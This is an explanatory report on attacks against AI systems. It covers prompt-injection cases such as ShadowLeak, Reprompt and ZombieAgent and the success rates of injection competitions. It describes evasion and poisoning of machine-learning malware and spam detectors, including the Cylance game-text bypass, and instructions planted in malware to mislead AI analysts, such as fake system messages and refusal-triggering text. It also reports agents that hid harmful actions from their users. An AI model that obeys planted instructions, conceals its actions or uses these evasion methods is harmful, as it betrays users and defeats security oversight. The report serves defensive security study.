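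In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the data came from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that an employer monitoring its own machines might therefore not have seen the request. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

Reprompt did require one click, on a genuine Microsoft link. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first request, so the attackers told Copilot to perform each action twice. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

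Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, but each removal has a drawback. An assistant without private data can't answer questions about the user's work. One that ignores outside email can't help with customers or suppliers, although Microsoft reportedly added an option to restrict this after EchoLeak. Data can leave by many routes, so blocking them all is difficult, even though doing so seems to limit the assistant least. In ZombieAgent, a variant of ShadowLeak, the attacker supplied a list of fixed addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could then spell out the data by visiting the matching addresses in sequence, without putting any private information in an address.

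The three conditions are specific to stealing data. Bankr's bot revealed no secrets, and the attacker needed only to get text to a system that could transfer money. An assistant that can delete files or make payments can therefore be dangerous even if it cannot send data out.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the Morse code theft was reported, Bankr confirmed that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. The attacker's method has not been confirmed. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed another prompt injection involving Grok, but he was quoting an explanation that Bankr's own AI bot had posted. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) mentions a victim who saw no sign that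 anyone else had logged in to his account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way.

Criminals have also set traps on websites for visiting AI agents. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden instructions for agents to pay a small fee, in one case for a "licence" to use some software. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, four of the 26 models Zscaler tested made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received money, but never the requested amount, so there is no evidence that a real agent paid.

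Legitimate companies sometimes try this too. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for data on the user's computer and for the agents' operating instructions. It had used them as an anti-abuse measure, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

### Success rates in 2026

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of text that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a file. To win, they had to make the agent do something harmful and then give its user an answer that showed no sign of it. In one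 scenario, participants had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions because they exclude most attacks that the agent's answer revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Despite the low rate per attempt for Opus 4.5, participants had succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios after about 12,000 attempts.

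Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one message. A real attacker might compensate by sending the same message to many people. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, an email to 10,000 employees with AI assistants would work on about 50 of them, assuming that every assistant read it and the success rate stayed the same.

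Attacks that worked on the strongest model also transferred best to other models. Those that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Gray Swan has continued the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026.

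Newer models do better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, compares models on a Gray Swan benchmark that allows the attacker 15 attempts. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, quoted the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
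| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%.

The models' ranking depends on the test. Anthropic also tested agents that operate a web browser. With extended thinking (a long reasoning trace before the answer) turned on and no additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5, which was second best on Gray Swan's benchmark, was by far the worst of these three. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser, raising the attack success rate from 17.8% to 31.5%, whereas the competition's organisers found signs that thinking helped another model, Kimi K2, resist attacks.

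The number of attempts matters just as much. VentureBeat reported February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But they aren't a random sample, and the tests of jailbreak defences showed that people who adapt to a defence often get much further than a prepared set of attacks.

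Companies are difficult to compare on prompt injection because they publish different kinds of results. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for four kinds of agent, some with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave one score for known attacks on connected apps and Google published no prompt-injection results with its models.

### Whether anyone can solve the problem

Security engineers often hope that prompt injection will become as rare as SQL injection, an older attack through web forms. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the database a command with a blank for the user's text and supplying that text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value, whatever it contains.

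In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against relying on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that the SQL solution works because a database processes commands and values differently, while a language model has no such separation. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that outsiders can always trick into misusing its powers. In his view, prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advises developers to limit the damage with fixed rules outside the model, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

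One rule he recommends is that an assistant handling someone's text should have no more permissions than that person has. This would have stopped EchoLeak, because an outsider has no right to read a company's files. It would also stop Copilot from comparing a supplier's email with the internal contract, which is the kind of job people buy it for.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is meant to keep more of that usefulness. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a set of rules before carrying it out.

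Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the plumber's latest invoice and email the amount due to their accountant. The program searches the inbox, uses the reading model to extract the amount, looks up the accountant in the user's contacts and sends the email. If the invoice contains hidden instructions to send the user's tax return, they may fool the reading model, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step for tax returns. If the accountant's address had come from the invoice instead of the contacts, a rule could block the email or require the user's confirmation.

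Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and says that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences. Losing seven percentage points seems worthwhile for an assistant with access to a company's files, but the average doesn't show which tasks become harder. CaMeL has the most trouble when the plan depends on the untrusted text, as when a user says "do whatever the plumber's email asks". Anyone who mainly wants an assistant to work through their inbox would therefore lose more usefulness than the benchmark suggests.

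The guarantee has limits. A false amount in the invoice would still reach the accountant, because changing a value doesn't change the plan. Someone also has to write the rules and think of every way data can leave. CaMeL would have stopped EchoLeak only if its rules had treated displaying an image as a way of sending data, which Microsoft's engineers hadn't fully anticipated. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where data will go, and suggests a purpose-built language instead. Microsoft has developed a similar system called FIDES, which also tracks the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

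David C cites CaMeL with approval, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. He doubts that anyone can make a model that never confuses instructions with data, and CaMeL's designers assume he is right. The evidence so far supports building systems this way, because even the best model in the 2026 tests still failed occasionally, and a fixed rule doesn't weaken when an attacker finds better wording. Developers do have to keep the rule in place as they update the system. An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent prompt injection, but the developers hadn't carried that rule over to the version the attacker robbed.

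## Evading machine-learning detectors: a copied email filter and a bypassed antivirus product

Prompt injection works on models that follow instructions, but many of the models that companies use for defence only classify files, messages or activity as harmful or harmless. To evade these models, an attacker tries to make something harmful look harmless. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77% of organisations have adopted AI for cybersecurity. The main uses are detecting phishing, or messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money (52%), responding to intrusions and anomalies (46%), and analysing user behaviour, such as an account suddenly downloading thousands of files (40%). Some newer tools use language models as analysts, but a conventional detector only gives each item a score.

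### A score and a threshold

A detector first turns a file or message into a list of numbers called features, such as the file's size or how often a word occurs. From these it calculates a score $P(m)$ for the item $m$, and it flags the item if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. *PhantomCall* (2026), a paper on evading malware detectors, defines evasion in similar terms. The attacker looks for an altered version $m^*$ with

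$$P(m^*) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad m^* \sim m$$

where $\sim$ means that the altered program still does what the original did. The second condition is the difficult one, since anyone can get malware past a detector by deleting the malicious part.

Suppose an antivirus product adds up points and blocks any file that scores 5 or more. The attacker has a piece of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment:

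| Feature | Points | Original file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypts many files quickly | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compresses its own code to hide it | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Has no publisher's signature | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains text typical of well-known software | −1 per passage | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | 8 | 4 |

The ransomware has to encrypt files, so the attacker keeps that feature and adds four passages of harmless text that the program never uses. The score falls to 4, and the program works as before. Real detectors combine thousands of features in more complicated ways, but the attacker still needs to know what lowers the score and which of those things can be added to the file without breaking it.

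### Copying Proofpoint's spam filter

Proofpoint's email filter wrote spam scores into email headers, the technical lines that users rarely look at, and messages that bounced could carry those scores back to the sender. In 2019, the researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected the scores and trained a surrogate model to predict them. The official vulnerability entry, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, warns that an attacker could use such a model to write emails that get better scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that the researchers used what they learned to bypass the live system.

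The attacker trains the surrogate like any other model, with emails as the inputs and their scores as the target outputs. Scores make training much easier than verdicts alone would. If changing one word lowers an email's spam score from 62 to 58, the attacker learns that the change helped, even if the filter blocks both versions. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can test thousands of wordings on it and send only the best few to the real filter. This works as long as the surrogate is mostly right about which changes help, even if some of its predicted scores are inaccurate.

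Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint said the copied score came from an engine that detects only spam, not malware, and was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block anything. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its model in real time for each recipient, and Proofpoint changed its spam rules every five minutes. The company advised customers to reject messages to nonexistent recipients, which stops the bounces, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective.

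These are reasonable points, though an interim score can still help an attacker if it influences the final decision, and new rules make a surrogate obsolete only if they change the filter behavior it learned. Neither the vulnerability entry nor Proofpoint's reply includes a success rate. The case is good evidence that outsiders can copy a filter when its scores are exposed, but weaker evidence that many malicious emails would have reached a well-configured inbox.

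### Cylance and the harmless game text

Cylance's antivirus product ran on the customer's own computer, so an attacker didn't need a surrogate. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product and used its own code to score any file they chose. Their *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the product reduced each file to 7,000 features, many of which depended on text inside the file. A separate mechanism made exceptions for certain families of legitimate programs, including an online game, apparently to prevent false positives.

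Ashkenazy and Zini guessed that Cylance had also trained its main model to accept the game. They added text from the game to malicious files without changing the malicious code. All ten programs from a list of the most common malware got through. So did about 84% of a larger sample of 384 files, whose average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 (malicious) to 1 (harmless), according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Adding the text more than once increased the success rate to 88.5%, or 340 files. The researchers also ran altered malware on virtual machines with the product switched on, and it didn't recognise the malicious behaviour.

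According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without giving the vendor a chance to prepare a patch. BlackBerry, which had bought Cylance that year, had a fix by 21 July. BlackBerry (2019) said it had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

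The two companies disagreed about how general the bypass was. Skylight called it universal, while BlackBerry said it affected one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an independent account by the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports that the bypass had a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests. "Universal" was an exaggeration on either figure, since the product still caught some files. But BlackBerry's description was also misleading, because an attacker who fooled that one component had overcome most of the product's protection. Cylance's founder, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the product also used signatures and fixed rules, but that the machine-learning component took precedence.

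They also disagreed about the fix. BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) says SE Labs, a testing company BlackBerry had asked to check the new version, altered malware in the same way and in other ways, and the product detected every variation. Skylight said on 7 September that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it hadn't been able to check the business one. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop this particular text and make similar bypasses harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on attacks against image recognition, and knew of no public evidence about whether files were equally easy to manipulate.

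### Altered numbers and working files

There is now much more evidence about files, but a lot of it comes from feature-space attacks, in which researchers change the features directly. Such an attack produces a list of numbers that a detector would accept, but there may be no working program with those numbers. If the attack reduces the number of system functions a program uses from 40 to 12, somebody still has to write ransomware that needs only 12. *CaFA* (2025) notes that these attacks are often impossible to carry out on real files or websites. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls the underlying difficulty the "inverse mapping problem". Converting a program to features discards information, so nobody can simply run the conversion backwards.

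In a problem-space attack, researchers change the program itself, but only in ways that should keep it working. They might add unused content or, on Android, transplant code from harmless apps. A high success rate with working files is therefore much better evidence of what criminals could do than a high success rate in feature space.

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 Windows malware detectors with altered programs. They trained all the detectors on the same set of roughly 600,000 files and used 5,000 programs for the attacks. Each attack could query a detector up to 500 times, and the changes ranged from small edits to megabytes of material copied from harmless software. The table shows five of the detectors. The first two scores are F1 scores, which combine how much malware a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The robustness score averages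 the detection rate over increasingly large alterations. A perfect detector would score 1 in every column.

| Detector | New files from the same period | Files from 2019 to 2022 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT, which uses features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a neural network that reads the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| BBDnn in a "certified" version | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
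| MalConv, a neural network that reads the first 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

MalConv matches the best detector on ordinary tests, so a buyer who saw only the first column would have no reason to avoid it. The second column also weakens Cylance's old claim that a customer could go years without an update, because the training files dated from 2017 or earlier and every detector did worse on later files.

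BBDnn's robustness may be partly accidental. It reads only the first 100 KB of a file, so much of the added material had no effect on it, and an attacker who knew this could put the material earlier in the file. The certified version, which classifies pieces of the file separately and takes a vote, has a mathematical guarantee against limited changes. But an attacker can add so much harmless content that the harmless pieces outvote the rest. Certification did help some of the weaker networks. Ponte and colleagues lacked the computing power to attack the certified detectors directly and used files they had prepared against other models, so the certified versions could be even less robust than they appear.

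The guess about Cylance's remaining features was therefore right for many neural networks, although these are research models and the best one was fairly robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found a weakness in a deployed system, Gmail's malware detection. That system depended partly on one neural network that identifies file types, and changing a few bytes could make the network get the type wrong. A scanner that works well can still miss malware if the file has been mislabelled.

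Phishing emails are easier to alter than malware because they contain no code that could break and only have to persuade a person. *Every Character Counts* (2025) tests changes to individual characters, which can fool a detector but may also make a careful reader suspicious. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) considers an attacker who rewords the email without seeing the detector's scores, and measures how much this reduces the detector's accuracy. A detector can lose more accuracy than another and still be better under attack, as when one falls from 98% to 80% and the other from 75% to 70%.

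### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Retraining keeps a detector up to date, but it also gives attackers a way to influence it. Antivirus companies collect suspicious files from customers and public sharing sites, and email providers learn from the messages that users report. An attacker can carry out data poisoning by submitting files or reporting messages directly, without waiting for a web crawler to collect the data.

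One way to defeat a detector is to make it block legitimate messages. Suppose 100 emails in the training data contain the word "invoice" and 10 of them are spam. If an attacker sends 300 more spam emails with that word and users correctly report them as spam, the share of "invoice" emails that are spam rises from 10% to 77.5%. The filter may then start blocking real invoices, and its owner may turn it off. Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the SpamBayes filter useless.

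The opposite approach is to train the detector to classify something malicious as harmless. Elie Bursztein, then head of Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate. Giorgio Severi and colleagues showed in 2021 that attackers may not need false labels. They hid a trigger in harmless programs, which a security company would correctly label as harmless. A detector trained on enough of these programs associates the trigger with harmless software and accepts malware that contains it. Cylance seems to have created a similar association by accident.

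A vendor can limit how much any one account contributes, and can test each new version on a trusted collection of files before releasing it. These checks slow the updates that make a surrogate obsolete. A filter that learns separately for each recipient, like Proofpoint's newer engine, probably limits the damage, because poisoning one person's filter shouldn't affect anyone else's.

### How much the other layers help

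Proofpoint and BlackBerry replied that the bypassed component was only one of several layers. This is a strong argument if an attacker has to get past all of them. If three layers each independently miss 20% of attacks, only 0.8% get past all three. But vendors also use early layers to save time by clearing files that look safe. If the second layer can clear a file without passing it on, the attacker has to get past only two layers, and 4% of attacks succeed.

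In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer malware detector based on what antivirus companies have disclosed about their products. The first layer compares a file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. The second is a model that examines the file without running it, and the third is a model that examines the program's behaviour in an emulator. Emulation takes about eight seconds per file. The standard version emulates every file that the first two layers haven't identified, so it needs at least four seconds per file on average. The fastest versions are roughly ten times as quick because they clear a file immediately if the second layer rates it very unlikely to be malicious.

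One of these fast versions still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with a false-positive rate of about 1%, but it did much worse under attack. Malware that the second layer misclassified as harmless never reached the third, and the third layer stopped almost none of the malware that did, because the researchers had trained it only on the few files that were difficult for the earlier layers to classify. The standard version was the most robust in nearly all the tests, but it delayed every harmless program by several seconds, which few customers would accept.

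Signatures were surprisingly useful, stopping about 75% of the altered malware in the standard version of the attack, partly because material copied from other programs can match a signature. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided them, they stopped about 25%. Vendors often store signatures on customers' computers, where attackers can extract them, so the lower figure seems safer to plan for.

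Even these results probably overstate the protection that the layers provide, because Ponte and colleagues prepared their attacks against only the first two and did not try to disguise the malware's behaviour. *Tarallo* (2025) shows how an attacker might disguise it by adding system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Other layers make evasion harder, but a vendor who mentions them should also be able to say whether an early layer can clear a file on its own, and whether anyone has tested the whole system against altered files.

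### What the defences gain and cost

Adversarial training means training the detector on altered malware as well as the originals. For each file $x_i$ with the correct label $y_i$, the developer looks for the permitted alteration that causes the largest error $L$, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x_i' \in A(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

*REPLICANT* describes this as one of the few defences that have consistently held up in tests. But it covers only the alterations in the set $A(x_i)$, so an attacker may find one that the developer left out. It is also slow, because the developer has to keep generating new attacks during training, and *EXE-Bench* omits it for this reason. The fastest published method that paper cites took 5.7 days to go through fewer than 300,000 files three times, whereas the best detector in *EXE-Bench* trained in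 four minutes once the features were ready.

When Proofpoint hid the scores, its customers lost some information about why the filter had blocked a message, but the filter worked as well as before. An attacker can still learn from the verdicts, although this may take up to 100 times as many queries, based on 2016 experiments on copying prediction services. The extra queries hinder an attacker much more when the detector runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can count them and block the account, than when the attacker can buy the product and query it privately without limit. Vendors can prevent private querying by moving the model to a server, but customers then have to stay online and send their files away for checking.

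An ensemble combines several models in the hope that an attack on one won't fool the others, but Cylance's product was an ensemble and was still bypassed. If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.1% of legitimate files, blocking whatever either one flags could reduce missed attacks to 4% and raise false positives to nearly 0.2%. The 4% figure holds only if the detectors make independent mistakes. Models trained on similar data often share weaknesses, and if every attack that fools one also fools the other, the second model adds only cost and false alarms.

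A more direct answer to the Cylance attack is to stop harmless evidence from lowering the score at all. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that such detectors, which it calls monotonic, can come with a guarantee. If a detector flags a program $P$, it also flags every version $P'$ that the attacker can make with the permitted changes:

$$f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \implies f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau$$

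where $\phi$ converts a program to features. In the points example, this would mean removing the row with negative points, so the altered ransomware would still score 8. However, a legitimate game that compresses its code, has no signature and encrypts many of its own files would also score 8, and its text could no longer save it. Cylance apparently favoured games because of false positives like these. A vendor could instead keep a list of hashes of known harmless programs, which an attacker can't transfer to malware by copying some text, but it would have to update the list every time one of the games released a patch.

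## Misleading AI security analysts: instructions hidden in malware and software packages

A conventional detector gives a file a score, but many security teams now also use a language model to read the file and explain it in words. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) notes that VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus products, offers AI summaries of suspicious code, and that Microsoft has built AI file analysis into its Defender security software. Models also help the staff who monitor an organisation's computers for intrusions by summarising alerts, deciding which ones a person should look at first, and recommending a response. Some models also act on files directly. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes set-ups in which a model takes malware apart using the analyst's own software, sometimes with permission to run commands on a computer.

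### Evidence that the attacker wrote

Much of what these models read comes from the attacker. A web server's log records the address each visitor requested, the name of their browser and any username they tried, all of which the visitor chooses. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that this makes prompt injection unusually easy. The EchoLeak attacker depended on Copilot retrieving a particular email, whereas someone attacking a web server can put instructions in the same request as the attack, and the defender's logging will store them for the model. Malware authors can also add instructions to a program, because unused text doesn't change how it runs.

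Text hidden in malware can cause a model to classify the malware as safe, refuse to analyse it, or use its own permissions to do something the attacker wants. Most published samples are designed to cause a false verdict or a refusal.

### Samples that asked for a clean verdict

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, where Check Point found it. The program, apparently named Skynet by its author, contained a message telling any AI that read it to disregard its existing instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 analyse the code, and neither model followed the message.

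The program looked unfinished. It collected login keys from the victim's computer but only printed them on the screen, and it set up resources that it never used. Check Point could only guess whether the author meant the message seriously.

On 30 November 2025, Koi Security reported a working attack in a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The package's name resembled that of a popular tool for checking code. Koi's *Two Years, 17K Downloads* explains that installing it sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to the attacker. The package also contained an unused sentence assuring AI scanners that the code was legitimate and tested. Koi's scanner, which looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools, flagged the package because of this sentence. Koi reported no tests on other models and said it didn't know whether the sentence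 had ever fooled a scanner.

The package had almost 17,000 downloads, but the hidden sentence probably led to few of them. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, shows that researchers had already reported the package as malicious in February 2024. According to Koi, the databases listed only the old version, while the attacker kept publishing new ones and npm removed none of them.

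*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a review for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, identifies FRUITSHELL as the earliest case, before Skynet. FRUITSHELL is a short script that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. A comment at the top, addressed to AI readers, describes it as a script that only generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers.

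### Making the model give up

In the best-documented case of 2026, the malware tries to make an AI analyst refuse to examine it. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that steals browser data and a copy of the keychain, where Macs store passwords. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, attributes the program with high confidence to hackers aligned with North Korea.

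The program contains 38 fake system messages, which report that the session has expired, the computer has run out of memory or the disk is full. The attackers surrounded them with markers like those an AI analysis tool might use to separate the file from the tool's own instructions. A model could therefore treat the messages as reports about its own session and abandon the analysis. SentinelLABS didn't report testing this on any model, so the case is good evidence of the attackers' intent but not of whether the technique worked.

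Someone uploaded the program to VirusTotal on 22 May. SentinelLABS noticed it after Apple added a detection rule for it in early June to XProtect, the malware scanner built into Macs. On 23 June, the VirusTotal products that examine files without running them still didn't detect it. Apple's rule matched only the hash of that file, so changing a single byte would have evaded the rule.

A simpler trick exploits safety training. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asks for help building a nuclear weapon. The attackers apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and never examine the malicious code. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) had drawn attention in June to similar text about nuclear and biological weapons. ESET also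 mentions an npm package that repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window before the model reached the harmful part.

### What works in controlled tests

Fetterman's review covers 84 samples from four malware families. The most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is far from reliable, but adding a paragraph to a file takes almost no effort.

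Pandey and Bhujang tested different kinds of injected text on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated artificial logs of common attacks and added text to fields that an attacker could control. The model then had to label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. Each test included 120 malicious logs, and the table gives the share on which the attack succeeded:

| Injected text and task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, and suspicious phrases removed | Marked, and only set answers allowed |
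|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command, labelling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim of authority, labelling | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False claim of authority, recommending | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitation of the log's structure, summarising | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitation of the log's structure, recommending | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct commands, like the one in Skynet, never produced a false label. Text that claimed to come from the security team was much more effective at this. Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers was less effective against these claims than marking the fields alone, presumably because the model read the claim before it chose an answer.

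Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Most of the bad ones left out the attack or played it down rather than calling the event harmless, so an automatic check for the word "benign" would have missed them. The one bad summary that the paper quotes does call the event benign, but the paper counts no such cases for that kind of text, so the scoring may not be exact. A newer model might well do better, but the attacker in these tests never saw the results and couldn't adapt.

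Choi and colleagues tested more capable models on 50 malicious Windows programs. They inserted unexecuted text into each one, presenting the program as part of a real security product and giving innocent reasons for its suspicious features. The story was plausible because security software also records keystrokes and inspects other programs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of the programs malicious before the text was added, and rated 30 of those 35 harmless afterward. Direct commands changed none of the 35 verdicts to harmless. The attack also worked on 16 of 40 Linux programs.

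GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted better, but they rated the altered programs as less severe, and with less confidence, even when their verdict stayed the same. This can still help an attacker, because security teams usually deal with the most severe cases first. Gemini still rated 15 of the 35 harmless when instructed to verify the file's claims.

AI code reviewers seem to have a similar weakness. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a study of how models look for security flaws, cites evidence that the best models now resist misleading comments in code. But it found that ordinary surrounding material could bias their verdicts, and that an attacker could exploit this with context that looks harmless. Training models to ignore commands therefore solves only the easier part of the problem, because an analyst still has to consider a file's contents, which may be deliberately misleading.

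### When the tool can act

An attacker who gets a false verdict still needs the malware to do its work. If the AI analyst can run commands, hidden instructions could make it do some of that work, for example by running the malware outside its isolated test machine or sending the analyst's passwords to an outside server. None of the samples above contained instructions to do this.

The evidence that hidden instructions could mislead AI security analysts comes from other kinds of agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites tests of programming agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, in which attacks succeeded 50 to 80% of the time. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports an experiment that worked without hidden instructions. Researchers found 120 websites whose documentation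 for AI agents mentioned software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when someone installed them. Within an hour, they had a response from inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The agents had followed the documentation, using permissions their owners had given them.

### Guardrail products

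Many organisations protect their chatbot or agent with a safeguard classifier bought from another company, which vendors usually call a guardrail. Like an AI malware analyst, a guardrail judges text that an attacker may have written.

Like any safeguard classifier, a guardrail may fail to interpret a disguised message that the model it protects can interpret. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes prompt injections hidden in encrypted text to get past AI guardrails. The vendor can use a more capable guardrail, but checking each message then costs more and takes longer.

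Guardrails that are themselves language models have another weakness, because an attacker can address them directly. In October 2025, the security company HiddenLayer reported an attack of this kind on OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit. The toolkit uses a model to score its own confidence that a message is an attack, and blocks the message if the score is high enough. The text in HiddenLayer's attack got the model to report a low score.

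Selling the same guardrail to many customers also helps attackers, who can buy it and test their text in private, as Skylight did with Cylance's antivirus product. A guardrail can still be worth having because it stops careless attacks cheaply. But a company shouldn't give an agent more permissions just because a guardrail is checking its inputs.

### Whether the hidden text gives the attacker away

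Fetterman argues that text meant for a model must be in plain language and is therefore always detectable. The argument is strong for the samples found so far. Developers of ordinary software have little reason to tell an AI that their code is harmless, and Koi caught the npm package because of such a sentence. A search for FRUITSHELL's comment would find all nine scripts that contain copies of it. An attacker who adds such a message may therefore make the malware easier to catch.

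Searching for text addressed to an AI may not always detect these attacks. Skynet's author encrypted most of the text in the program, so an AI agent that decrypts files could read messages that a simple search had missed. Some legitimate projects also include instructions for AI programming tools, so a scanner can't flag every sentence addressed to an AI. The cover story that fooled Gemini would be even harder to detect, because it gave no instructions and read like product documentation.

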